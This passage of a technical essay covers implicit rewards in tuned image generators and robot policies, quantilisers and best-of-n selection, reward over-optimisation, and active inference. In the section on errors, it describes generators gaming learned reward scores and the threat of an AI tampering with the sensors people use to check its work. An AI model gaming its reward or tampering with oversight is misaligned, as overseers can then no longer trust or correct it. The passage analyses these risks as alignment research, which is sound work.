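| The same plus $\log Z$ | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| Log-ratio to a uniform distribution | −0.13 | 0.45 | −0.58 |

The fourth row contains the logarithms of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so we get the original reward back exactly. Someone who didn't know $Z$ would still have the third row, which has the same ranking and gaps as the reward. Someone who didn't know $\beta$ either would have the reward only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, as with a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. However, $Z$ differs from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell from the log-ratios whether a good dog picture gets a higher reward than a good cat picture.

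#### Other things called utility

In some training methods, "utility" means something else. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues developed Diffusion-KTO, a method that trains on likes and dislikes of individual images. It applies a utility function to the implicit reward, measured from a reference point. The idea comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Li and colleagues tested a loss-averse function, a risk-seeking one, and an S-shaped one that is risk-averse for gains and risk-seeking for losses. They used the S-shaped function because it performed best.

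A version of Stable Diffusion was tuned on 237,530 desirable images and 690,538 undesirable ones. PickScore, a network that predicts people's preferences, then scored the tuned model's image higher than the original model's for 85.2% of prompts. The tuning changed the model's behaviour, but the training loss uses an S-shaped function to model human judgement, and the generator doesn't evaluate its own images with that function.

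*Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "utility function" for the weight that a pair of images receives in each update. The function gives more weight to pairs that the model doesn't yet separate in the right direction. It controls how fast the model learns from each pair, so it isn't a utility over images.

### The ranking depends on the reference

The last row of the table compares the same tuned model with a uniform distribution, which gives each image a probability of one third. The ranking is now B over A over C, whereas the comparison with the base model gave C over B over A.

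*Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) in effect makes the second comparison. It uses the average log-likelihood of a response under a language model as the reward, without a reference model, and describes this reward as reflecting the model's inherent preferences. This method would rank C last among the three images, although training increased C's probability by the largest factor.

If we can choose the reference freely, we can derive any ranking of outputs from a single model. For any scores $u(x)$, a reference proportional to $\pi(x)e^{-u(x)}$ makes the log-ratio equal to $u(x)$ plus a constant.

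The base model is a good reference for predicting the effects of training. Comparing with a uniform distribution shows only how often each image appears. By comparing with the base model, we can predict that halving the KL penalty will raise C's share from 19% to 37%. We can also predict that the same reward, applied to a base model that makes the three images equally often, would produce C 60% of the time, B 33% and A 7%. These predictions could fail, so the reward is more than a restatement of the frequencies we calculated it from.

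The choice of reference model isn't always straightforward. In Linear-DPO, the reference model moves a little toward the current model after each update. If training settles down, the reference catches up, and the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities approaches zero for every output, however much the model has changed since the start. One could compare the finished model with the original base model instead, but that log-ratio need not match any reward that the preference comparisons supported.

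### Comparing two diffusion models

For a diffusion model the log-ratio is hard to compute, but its gradient is easy to get. The score of one model minus the score of another is

$$\nabla_x \log p_t^{(2)}(x) - \nabla_x \log p_t^{(1)}(x) = \nabla_x \log \frac{p_t^{(2)}(x)}{p_t^{(1)}(x)}.$$

Nuti and colleagues use this to define the relative reward of an "expert" model 2 with respect to a base model 1. Their theorem assumes that both samplers start from the same noise and receive the same random draws. The difference between the two drifts is then the only correction to the base sampler's drift that makes it follow the expert's path at every moment. If both networks have learned their scores exactly, this correction comes from the gradient of a function $\rho(x,t)$, which is unique up to an added constant at each noise level.

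For a finished image, $\rho$ is the log-ratio from the previous pages. For a noisy image, it is the exact value from the section on guidance, which accounts for what the image could still become. Adding the gradient of an exact $\rho$ to the base model's score therefore gives exact tilting.

The practical method trains a third network whose gradient matches the difference between the two models' outputs. It needs no simulator and doesn't train a new policy. Nuti and colleagues tested it on a ball moving through four mazes. For each maze, they trained one base model on routes between random points and eight experts, each on routes to one fixed goal, for a total of 32 experts. When they mapped the learned reward across each maze, it peaked at the true goal in 78% of cases, with about the same success rate in simple and complicated mazes. Using only the learned reward, a simple classifier distinguished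 an expert's routes from the base model's with an average accuracy of 84%, ranging from 65% to 97%.

Each of these experts learned its goal by imitating routes, without needing a reward, so recovering a reward from a model isn't evidence that the model was trained on one. The method describes whatever distinguishes two distributions. If an expert's recordings had also come from a slower ball, the relative reward would also favour slowness.

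A further experiment tested whether guiding a model with the learned reward could improve its behaviour. On three simulated walking and running robots, the reward raised a weak base model's average score from 27.8 to 32.4. Most of the gain came from one robot, whose score rose from 28.2 to 38.4. Guiding the model with a classifier trained to tell expert from base behaviour gave an average of 27.8, almost no improvement. The same learned reward also raised a better model's average score from 71.4 to 78.8. The classifier raised it to 75.7 and did slightly better than the reward on one of the robots. The transfer to the better model is the most encouraging result, because it tests the reward on a model that the experimenters hadn't used to fit it.

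Nuti and colleagues also compared Stable Diffusion with Safe Stable Diffusion, a version designed to avoid violent, hateful and other inappropriate images. They used prompts written to trick the original into producing such images. The learned reward separated the two systems' outputs with over 90% accuracy. In the batches they inspected, the images with the highest reward were harmless and those with the lowest were typically disturbing.

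Safe Stable Diffusion has exactly the same weights as the original Stable Diffusion. Its designers changed only the sampling loop, adding guidance away from undesirable prompts. The relative reward is therefore a property of the whole running system, so extracting it successfully can't show that the network itself contains a preference for harmless images.

### Reading a reward from a single policy

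Two papers from 2026 recover a reward from a single diffusion model trained on an expert's actions. In *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) assume the expert chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. $Q$ is the total reward the expert can expect after that action, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and $\alpha$ sets how random the choices are. The gradient of $Q$ with respect to the action is then $\alpha$ times the policy's score.

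The assumption contains an implicit reference policy, the uniform one, because an expert with nothing to gain would choose every action equally often. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the reference explicit. They choose a reference policy, such as a uniform or Gaussian one, and subtract its score before fitting $Q$.

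A gradient with respect to actions can't show how good a state is, because adding the same amount to every action's value in that state changes neither the gradient nor the policy. Ji and colleagues conclude that the recovered scores can rank actions within a state but can't compare actions in different states. When they trained new robot controllers directly on these scores, performance stopped improving early. They attribute this to the scores sometimes favouring staying in common situations over making progress. Subtracting the average score of random actions in the same state largely solved the problem and brought success close to the level reached with a dense reward designed for the task.

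Chen and colleagues estimate the missing offset for each state. They use the fact that nothing more can be earned after a task ends, and penalise estimates that imply large rewards between consecutive states. They then subtract the value of the next state to get the reward for a single step. Across six tasks, the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, and an average rank correlation of 0.85. The best averages among eight earlier methods were 0.69 and 0.76. Removing the estimated offset made results worse on every type of task.

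These are good results for robots, but they depend on the expert having chosen its actions for the sake of a reward. Applying the same formula to Stable Diffusion with a uniform reference gives the log-density, which is where the 2022 claim started. We have reason to think the robot's demonstrator chose the more probable actions because they led to more reward, but no reason to think smooth, blurry images have higher density because anyone was aiming for them. Even for the robot, the reward primarily describes the demonstrator, and the policy may have learned only to copy the demonstrator's actions.

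### When no exact reward exists

The uniqueness result requires exact scores. For real networks, there may be no function $\rho$ whose gradient matches the difference in scores, because the field an ordinary score network learns need not be conservative.

For example, the field that assigns the arrow $(-y, x)$ to each point $(x, y)$ of the plane is not the gradient of any function. Its arrows circulate anticlockwise around the origin. On the unit circle they have length 1 and point along the circle, so integrating the field over one anticlockwise lap gives $2\pi$. If the field were the gradient of a function, the integral would be the function's value at the end of the lap minus its value at the start, which is zero because the lap ends where it began.

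Nuti and colleagues deal with this by looking for the conservative field closest to the difference between the two models, which exists under a mild condition. Ji and colleagues avoid it by making their network output a single number and taking its gradient. They argue that a field that isn't conservative implies cyclic preferences. If three actions are placed on the circle a third of a lap apart, moving anticlockwise from each action to the next gains about 2.1, including from the third back to the first. Each action appears to be better than the one before it, as in the circle of cat, dog and horse.

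But an agent with cyclic preferences chooses one action from each pair, whereas the field doesn't determine a choice between two actions until we pick a route between them. Going from the first action to the second gains 2.1 by the short way round and loses 4.2 by the long way round, against the arrows.

Circulation may not even affect the samples. Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, show that a deterministic sampler still produces the right distribution if the error $r$ in its score satisfies

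$$\nabla\cdot r + r\cdot\nabla\log p = 0$$

at every point and noise level. For a round bell curve in the plane, the field $(-y, x)$ satisfies this condition. It carries each point around the centre, through places that are all equally dense, so as many points arrive at each place as leave it. The sampler with the extra rotation takes different paths but produces exactly the same population of samples. Horvat and Pfister prove that a conservative field is neither necessary nor sufficient for exact sampling.

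A model's preferences over *finished* images can therefore be free of cycles even when no exact $\rho$ exists. A sampler produces some distribution of images, whatever its score field. If two samplers both have positive densities over the same images, the log-ratio of those densities ranks the images without cycles. There may still be no function whose gradient turns one sampler into the other at every noise level.

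The measured deviations are also small. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *On Investigating the Conservative Property of Score-Based Generative Models*, used a scale on which a conservative field scores 0 and the purely rotating field above scores 1. Ordinary score networks trained on four sets of small images scored between 0.0007 and 0.0023. The scale uses squares, so the rotating part amounts to roughly 3% to 5% of the local variation in the field. For CIFAR-10, an added penalty cut the score by more than half but hardly changed sample quality. The distance from real images, on a standard measure, fell only from 7.48 to 7.21. However, the sampler needed 124 evaluations of the network instead of 170.

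Forcing the field to be conservative did much more harm in their experiments, with a distance of 16.66. Salimans and Ho (2021) had found in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?* that conservative networks can do just as well as unconstrained ones if the two designs are comparable. A more recent result from Guth and colleagues agrees. The disagreement suggests that the network's design matters more than the constraint.

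A relative reward is more sensitive to these errors than a single model's score. If light tuning changes the score by only a few percent and the two networks don't share the same errors, errors of similar size could make up much of the difference between the networks. The closest conservative field might then reflect little of the tuning.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even a perfectly tuned model doesn't completely determine its reward. Rafailov and colleagues show this for language models by treating each token as an action. For example, a model might write X or Y, then a closing token, and receive a reward of 1 with the closing token if it wrote X. If the base model writes X half the time and $\beta = 1$, the optimally tuned model writes X 73% of the time. The log-ratio is 0.38 for X, −0.62 for Y and 0 for the closing token, which both models always write.

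The reward came with the last token, although reading these numbers token by token would suggest that it came with the first. A reward of 1 for writing X would have produced exactly the same model. In general, each token's log-ratio gives its reward plus the change in how promising the text is. Rewards that differ only by such changes lead to the same optimal policy. The difference doesn't affect what the model writes now, but it would matter if someone trained the model further in a setting where texts can break off before the end.

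Rafailov and colleagues also prove that every language model is optimal for some reward on tokens, though they concede that this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. The result holds even for a network with random weights, so the triviality argument applies here too.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a broader limit in 2018. They divided an agent into a reward and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour, and showed that very different pairs fit any behaviour equally well. The tuned model of the three images could have the dog reward and a planner that favours higher reward, the opposite reward and a planner that favours lower reward, or no reward and a planner that produces these frequencies directly. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because degenerate pairs like the last one can be as simple as any other.

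This makes it hard to infer what people want, because nobody has a full description of the human planner. It is less of a problem for a tuned model, because its developers know the base model, the penalty and the training rule. They can rule out the reversed reward because they know that training raised the probability of high-scoring outputs. But the DPO formula describes the optimum of training, so if training stops early, the log-ratio will usually understate the reward. It may do so unevenly, for example by more on topics that rarely came up.

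A method for inferring a model's reward can be tested by training a model on a known reward and checking whether the method recovers it. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) does this for toxic language. It trains a reward model on toxicity labels, tunes language models with it, infers a reward from the tuned models, and compares the inferred reward with the original. If the two disagree, the inference may have failed, or the tuned model may not have learned the intended reward.

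### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

A model can fail to learn the intended reward even when it earns high scores. Suppose developers want good pictures of dogs, and in every picture that people preferred during training, the dog happened to be on a sunny lawn. Updates that improve the dogs or add lawns then raise the score equally. The training scores can't show which the model has learned, but asking it for a dog in a kitchen might.

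Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against assuming that a trained agent aims at reward. In policy-gradient training, the reward determines how strongly an update reinforces the computations that led to an output. Those computations need not represent reward. On this view, an agent would seek reward for its own sake only if training had reinforced computations directed at reward, and training with a reward doesn't guarantee that.

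One reply is that training favours whatever earns reward, and an agent that aims at reward directly should earn at least as much as one that follows cruder habits. If it understood how its outputs would be scored, it could do well even where those habits failed. This reply seems strongest for capable language models, which can represent facts about their own training. It is weak for Stable Diffusion, which receives a prompt and a noisy image and has no apparent way to find out how anyone will score the result. The reply also assumes that training will lead an agent to aim at reward, but an agent that never tries this is never reinforced for it.

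Turner's argument applies less well to systems that evaluate a reward while they run. A chess program that searches for a win uses its definition of winning at every move, and a guided maze planner uses the gradient of its reward at every denoising step.

Suppose someone replaces the dog classifier with one that gives A the highest score of the three images. With guidance, the sampler favours A from the next image onward. The tuned network continues to produce 29% A, 52% B and 19% C until someone trains it again. Its output still reflects the old classifier's ranking and doesn't respond to the change in reward, just as the fixed chess network doesn't respond to a new rule for the knight.

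The DPO formula is consistent with this, because the implicit reward ranks images, not events such as receiving a high score. Recovering that reward exactly would show which outputs training made more likely, but not that the network represents the reward or would act to obtain it.

The implicit reward may therefore be more useful for predicting what a tuned model will do than the reward function its developers wrote. In the lawn example, the developers' function could give two kitchen pictures the same score, while the tuned model's log-ratio was higher for the one with grass outside the window. Measuring the log-ratios on prompts not used in training would reveal the mistake.

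## Sampling good outcomes or searching for the best one

A reward learned from people's comparisons, or inferred from a tuned model, ranks the kinds of output that appeared in training. A search for the highest-scoring output can lead to outputs very different from those. In 2022, alignment researchers debated whether a learned standard would still work for such outputs, using generated faces as an example.

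### The argument about faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence. One part of that argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a future shaped by goals that leave out one important part of them could be almost worthless. Grace answered that faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet image generators don't forget the nose. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

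1. A small omission ruins a face, just as it is supposed to ruin a description of human values.
2. Machine learning systems learn from examples to make faces with nothing important missing.
3. Learning human values is a similar problem.
4. So fragility alone is no reason to expect learned values to have something important missing.

The researcher Nate Soares replied on Twitter, in an answer copied into the comments. He implied that he wouldn't be persuaded until the "allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He later explained that AIs can work out what a face is, but that the most face-like thing they could produce wouldn't look very human. Among his other objections was that an AI may know a human concept without anyone being able to make the AI pursue it.

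One commenter thought the request was confused. The commenter wrote that a machine learning researcher would take it to mean starting the generator from the densest point of its noise distribution, which produces a perfectly normal face. (The densest *image* is different, as the blurs and cartoons showed.) If Soares meant the image that a face classifier scores highest, the commenter didn't see the relevance, because nobody uses generators that way.

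A critic of Grace's analogy answered that an AI optimising for some property would look for the states with the most of it, and that someone who wants a really good essay doesn't want the most likely one. A defender of the analogy then compared a function that turns noise into realistic faces with one that scores a predicted future roughly as a human would. The defender argued that machine learning has mastered the first, so it can probably learn the second. The defender also said Soares had misunderstood face generators, which don't maximise a face score.

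The critic had never claimed that they do, and thought this was exactly why the analogy fails:

1. A face generator only has to produce typical faces.
2. A function that scores futures is useful because something selects futures by their scores.
3. A function can be accurate about typical cases and badly wrong about the cases it scores highest.
4. So success at generating faces doesn't show that a learned scoring function can withstand optimisation.

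Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, made much the same reply. Face generators show that AI can sample from an existing distribution, but there are no existing examples of superhuman performance to sample from. The obvious alternative is to search for the image that a face-recognition network scores highest, but that image is not a face.

Another participant thought Soares and Grace were using the example for different purposes. On this reading, Grace claimed only that learned models of complicated things don't leave out anything important, which could be true even if classifiers are easy to fool.

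### Where errors matter

A distribution over states gives the frequency of each state, and a utility function gives its value. The two need different kinds of accuracy. Suppose a learned score agrees with people's judgement except on one outcome in a million, which it wrongly rates highest. Random sampling will produce that outcome about once in a million draws, but a search for the highest score will return it every time if it can reach every outcome.

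Small errors are harmless if they are small everywhere, as Jenner and Treutlein point out. Let $U$ be the true utility and $U'$ the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s^*$ is the truly best state and $s'$ the state with the highest learned utility, then

$$U(s^*) \le U'(s^*) + \varepsilon \le U'(s') + \varepsilon \le U(s') + 2\varepsilon,$$

so optimising the learned utility loses at most $2\varepsilon$. But low average error on training examples doesn't give us this guarantee, because it puts no limit on the error in a rare state. Jenner and Treutlein's main worry is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check its work. A score trained on people's judgements could be right in nearly every ordinary case and still give the tampering top marks. More judgements from people who see only the sensor readings wouldn't correct it.

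The defender replied that nobody needs to maximise a learned score on its own. To get a good essay, one should sample from the distribution of good essays, which requires a model of essays as well as a judge of quality. A planner could combine a model of possible futures with a judge of outcomes, as the guided maze planners do on a small scale. The critic accepted that staying close to a base distribution keeps generated faces realistic, but doubted that it would work for ambitious plans. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how strongly one can select for a high learned score before the score becomes misleading.

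### Selecting without maximising

The mildest option is to condition on a good outcome, which guidance with a weight of 1 is meant to do. If a judge accepts 1% of a base model's outputs, conditioning on acceptance makes each accepted output 100 times as common and removes the rest. The base model could have produced any of the remaining outputs, and their proportions relative to one another stay the same.

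A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, conditions on rank. It draws at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the base distribution $p$. Let $c(x)$ be the harm done by outcome $x$, which can be zero but not negative. The quantiliser's expected harm is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } q} p(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c].$$

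The inequality holds because the sum covers only some of the outcomes in the base distribution's expected harm. With $q = 1\%$, expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. This bound is useful because it doesn't require knowing what the harm is or how to measure it. Taylor also showed that no other method with the same guarantee for every possible harm achieves a higher expected score.

Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes its use with image generators, where it improves results without changing the model but needs more computation per image.

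We can calculate how far best-of-$n$ moves from the base model without knowing anything about the outputs. Let $u$ be an output's rank by score under the base model, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The highest of $n$ draws is below $u$ only if all $n$ are, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. If no two outputs have the same score, the KL divergence from the base model is

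$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This grows very slowly with $n$, from 3.62 nats for the best of 100 to only 8.21 for the best of 10,000. Since $nu^{n-1}$ is never more than $n$, best-of-$n$ also has a harm bound like the quantiliser's, with $n$ in place of $1/q$.

Suppose a model proposes plans, and the true value of an ordinary plan is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A learned score rates these plans correctly. But one plan in 10,000 is a loophole, which scores above 1 and is worth nothing.

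| $n$ | KL from base (nats) | Chance of choosing a loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The average score keeps rising down the table, but the true value peaks at about $n = 100$. A quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ does about as well as best-of-100, with an average value of 0.99. Its chance of a loophole is 1%, the maximum the bound allows. If a loophole were harmful, with a value of −1,000, the best choice would be $n = 2$. The right amount of selection depends on how bad the score's mistakes are, which the score doesn't measure.

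The table also helps show when it is useful to attribute a utility function to a system. Someone who assumes that the best-of-100 planner maximises its score will predict a loophole every time and be wrong 99 times in 100. The same prediction is almost always right for a planner that takes the best of 100,000, even though the model and the score are the same.

#### What the bounds leave out

These bounds are only as good as the base distribution. If one base plan in 100 is disastrous, a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ may choose only disastrous plans. The bounds also weaken quickly over a series of decisions. A quantiliser that picks each of ten successive actions from the top 10% can make some sequences of actions ten billion times as likely as under the base model.

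A KL penalty, the usual restraint in reward training, gives a weaker guarantee because it limits the average log-ratio, not the largest. In the example above, moving 1% of the probability onto loopholes makes them 100 times as common but adds only about 0.04 nats to the KL divergence. If loopholes score highly enough, tuning will make them more common despite the penalty.

### Making faces with a model that hasn't seen any

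The critic imagined training a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, then using a classifier to guide it toward faces. The critic predicted that getting good faces would be very fiddly or impossible, and that the results would tend to be weird and nightmarish. The critic thought guidance ordinarily works well for faces because they are already common in the base model's distribution, so an image can be both face-like and realistic.

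*Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides an indirect test. It used a diffusion model trained on bedrooms to restore photographs of faces with 70% of their pixels missing. The method adjusts the generator's starting noise until the generated image matches the remaining pixels. Early attempts had the straight edges and boxy shapes of a bedroom, but these gradually faded and the right face emerged. On a standard measure of accuracy, the bedroom model scored 32.8 decibels. A model trained on faces scored 33.8 with the same method, and a widely used method with a full-strength face model scored 32.0.

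This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it seems, because the remaining 30% of the pixels in a 256-by-256 colour image amount to about 60,000 numbers, all taken from the face that the model was supposed to produce. Jia and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the chance of settling on the wrong image shrinks exponentially with the number of measurements. The right image's low probability under the base model enters the bound only as a multiplying factor, so enough measurements can overcome it. A classifier supplies far less information, because it only measures how face-like an image is.

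When the measurements constrained the image less, the mismatched model failed. Jia and colleagues removed a central square, 60% of the picture's width and height, from photographs of churches and used a model trained on faces to fill it in. The model produced something that looked like a face. The square covers only 36% of the picture, about half as much as was missing from the faces, but no pixels remain inside it to show what belongs there.

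This failure is closer to the critic's scenario and gives the prediction some support. It isn't decisive, because the experiment used no classifier and ran the mismatched models for only three denoising steps. A model trained on everything except human faces might also do considerably better than one trained only on bedrooms, since its training data would include skin, hair and animals.

### Optimising a learned score too hard

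Another commenter predicted that if a face generator kept training after the network that judges its faces had stopped learning, it would start making strange, inhuman images. Reward training usually works this way, with a generator learning against a fixed reward model, so we can check the prediction there.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several rewards for about 3,000 steps each. Training on the Human Preference Score, a network trained to predict which images people like, led to vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours. The generator's scores on the measures began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps. Rewarding the generator when an object detector found the requested objects led to plain scenes centred on those objects, and scores for aesthetics and predicted human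 preference fell. Every reward they tried, including a combination of these two, produced structural errors such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as free of such errors and the other as flawed. HPS gave the flawless image the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. Another network, trained to predict aesthetic ratings, did so in only 84. Training on these scores therefore does almost nothing to stop the generator from adding extra limbs, and sometimes rewards it for doing so.

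However, the trained generators still scored higher than the original on WISE, a separate benchmark. The one trained on HPS scored 0.45 for realism, compared with 0.36 before training. The evidence of decline comes from automated scores and inspection of the images. It doesn't include people's preferences over the course of training, so we can't say at which step people would have started to prefer earlier versions.

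Other recent results for image generators are also mixed. According to *NormGuard* (2026), optimising for HPS or PickScore can cause excessive sharpening, skewed colours and unnatural lighting even as the score rises. But with the reward model in *Z-Reward* (2026), scores for realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and agreement with the prompt all rose steadily, and people confirmed the improvement in blind comparisons. The risk of over-optimisation thus depends on the reward and the amount of training, and the score can rise whether the images get better or worse.

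The risk may grow as generators improve, because the remaining differences in score are then a weaker guide to quality. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) used PickScore to score 307,772 images from four strong generators. The scores were bunched near the top of the scale, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of the mean. *CAST* also compared pairs of images made from the same prompt, using a test that checks each object, number and spatial relation in the prompt separately. PickScore and this test agreed on the better image only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time. People may like an attractive picture with the wrong number of cows, so this doesn't show that PickScore is bad at predicting preferences. A generator trained to satisfy the separate checks improved on difficult prompts and in overall quality.

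For language models, the clearest measurement of human judgement comes from an earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries against a reward model to different degrees and asked people to compare them with the dataset's human-written reference summaries. With light optimisation, people preferred the model's summaries more often. With more optimisation, they preferred them less often, although the reward model kept predicting improvement, and eventually its scores were anticorrelated with people's preferences.

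Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of this curve. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. For best-of-$n$, the improvement according to the large model followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller model. True quality therefore rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then declines, much as in the table of plans. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve and moved much further from the base model for a similar gain, so a given KL divergence is not equally dangerous for every method.

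### How much selection is enough

These results support the critic's claim that a score can be accurate enough for ordinary cases and still fail under optimisation. They also weaken Grace's third premise, because a network that predicts which pictures people like resembles learned human values much more closely than a face generator does, and HPS left out something important, whether a body has the right number of limbs.

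But the omission was easy to repair once people had noticed it. Using only about 200 example images, Hong and colleagues built an additional reward that scored the flawless image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding it to HPS raised the generator's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but made the images somewhat less attractive. Grace's optimism is most reasonable where people can recognise the mistakes, as they could here. Sensor tampering is so worrying because it leaves people unable to recognise them.

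Soares's question is a good test for any system that searches for the highest score, and we have little reason to expect any learned score discussed here to pass it. It is a poor test for a system that samples from good outcomes, because such a system can use a score that fails badly at its maximum, as the best-of-100 planner does. The outcomes people want must still be common enough for mild selection to find them.

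The critic doubted that they would be. Most good futures probably look strange by present standards, and a planner that must stay close to what people have done can't reach them. If only one plan in a billion would achieve some goal, a quantiliser needs a $q$ of about one in a billion to choose such plans regularly. At that $q$, its bound allows harm to increase a billionfold.

The defender answered that a planner can be retrained on its own plans, so that unusual plans become typical. This would make new kinds of plan reachable, but it doesn't avoid the problem. If each round keeps the top 1% of plans by the same score and retrains on them, three rounds amount to selecting the top one in a million from the original distribution. The score's mistakes accumulate along with its successes unless people check the plans between rounds and correct the score.

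## Goals as predictions

In the debate about faces, the defender proposed sampling from a distribution of good outcomes instead of maximising a score. Some researchers go further and treat such a distribution as the goal itself. On this view, a goal is a generative model of how things should go, and an agent pursues it by acting to make events match the model. A system could then have a goal without a utility function.

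### Conditioning on success

Control as inference is the plainest version of the idea. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts with a model of what each action leads to and adds a yes-or-no variable $\mathcal{O}_t$ for each time step, meaning roughly "this step went well". Its probability depends on the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

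$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

This is a probability only if no reward is above zero, but we can arrange that by subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them. The planner then assumes that every step went well and uses Bayes' rule to work out what probably happened. For a whole trajectory $\tau$ of states and actions,

$$p(\tau \mid \mathcal{O}_{1:T} = 1) \propto p(\tau)\, e^{\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)}.$$

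This is a tilted distribution over trajectories instead of images. If the result of every action is certain, choosing actions this way maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the choices.

When an action's outcome is partly random, its value depends on $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{V}]$, where $V$ is the value of the state that follows, so one excellent possibility can outweigh several likely disasters. The same kind of average gave the right answer for guided image generation because a sampler can steer every later step, but a planner can't control chance events. Levine explains that the calculation treats the agent as if it had some control over them, and he corrects this by holding their probabilities at the true values and adjusting only the choice of actions.

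### Preferences as prior beliefs

Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things keep their surprise low. Surprise is the negative log-probability that an organism's model gives to what the organism observes. An organism can lower it by changing its model or by changing the world. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) applies this to goals by treating preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. On this view, a hungry animal expects to be fed and acts to make that expectation true.

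To plan, the agent gives each policy $\pi$ a score called expected free energy and favours low scores. As *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) writes it, with the time indices left out here,

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\big)\big].$$

Here $q(o\mid\pi)$ is the agent's forecast of its observations under the policy, and $p_C(o)$ is the distribution of observations it prefers. The first part is low when the agent expects to see what it prefers. The second part rewards information, measured by how much the agent expects its beliefs about the hidden state $s$ to change.

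*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that we can define the preferred distribution from a reward function by setting $p_C(o) \propto e^{R(o)}$. The preference part is then expected reward in another notation. Here $\ln p_C$ is a utility function, unlike the log-probability in Stable Diffusion, because the agent uses it to choose between policies and separately predicts each policy's outcomes.

Suppose an agent sits in a dark room, and there is an even chance of food behind the door. If it stays, it will certainly see no food. Opening the door would show it whether there is food, a gain of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, nats of information.

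| Preferred chance of seeing food | $G$ if it stays | $G$ if it opens the door |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The agent does better by opening the door in the first two cases and by staying in the third. When its preferred chance of food is 50%, it doesn't prefer food to no food and opens the door solely to gain information.

Ordinary reward maximisers can also seek information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) argues that expected free energy approximates the best policy for a reward-maximising agent that accounts for what it will learn.

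### The dark room

If an agent only avoids surprise, it seems that it should find an empty, dark room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation. Friston answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. An animal whose model predicts a varied world finds a dark room surprising and leaves, while an animal that evolved to live in caves stays. Thornton, an information theorist, objects that if an agent may have any model at all, the claim that it avoids surprise is true by definition.

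Sun and Firestone (2020) make the same complaint in *The Dark Room Problem*. Their example is the explanation that people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Such an explanation fits any behaviour, which is also the problem with an unconstrained utility function. They also ask why a thirsty agent should drink when it could remove the error just as well, and perhaps with less effort, by revising the prediction "I will drink".

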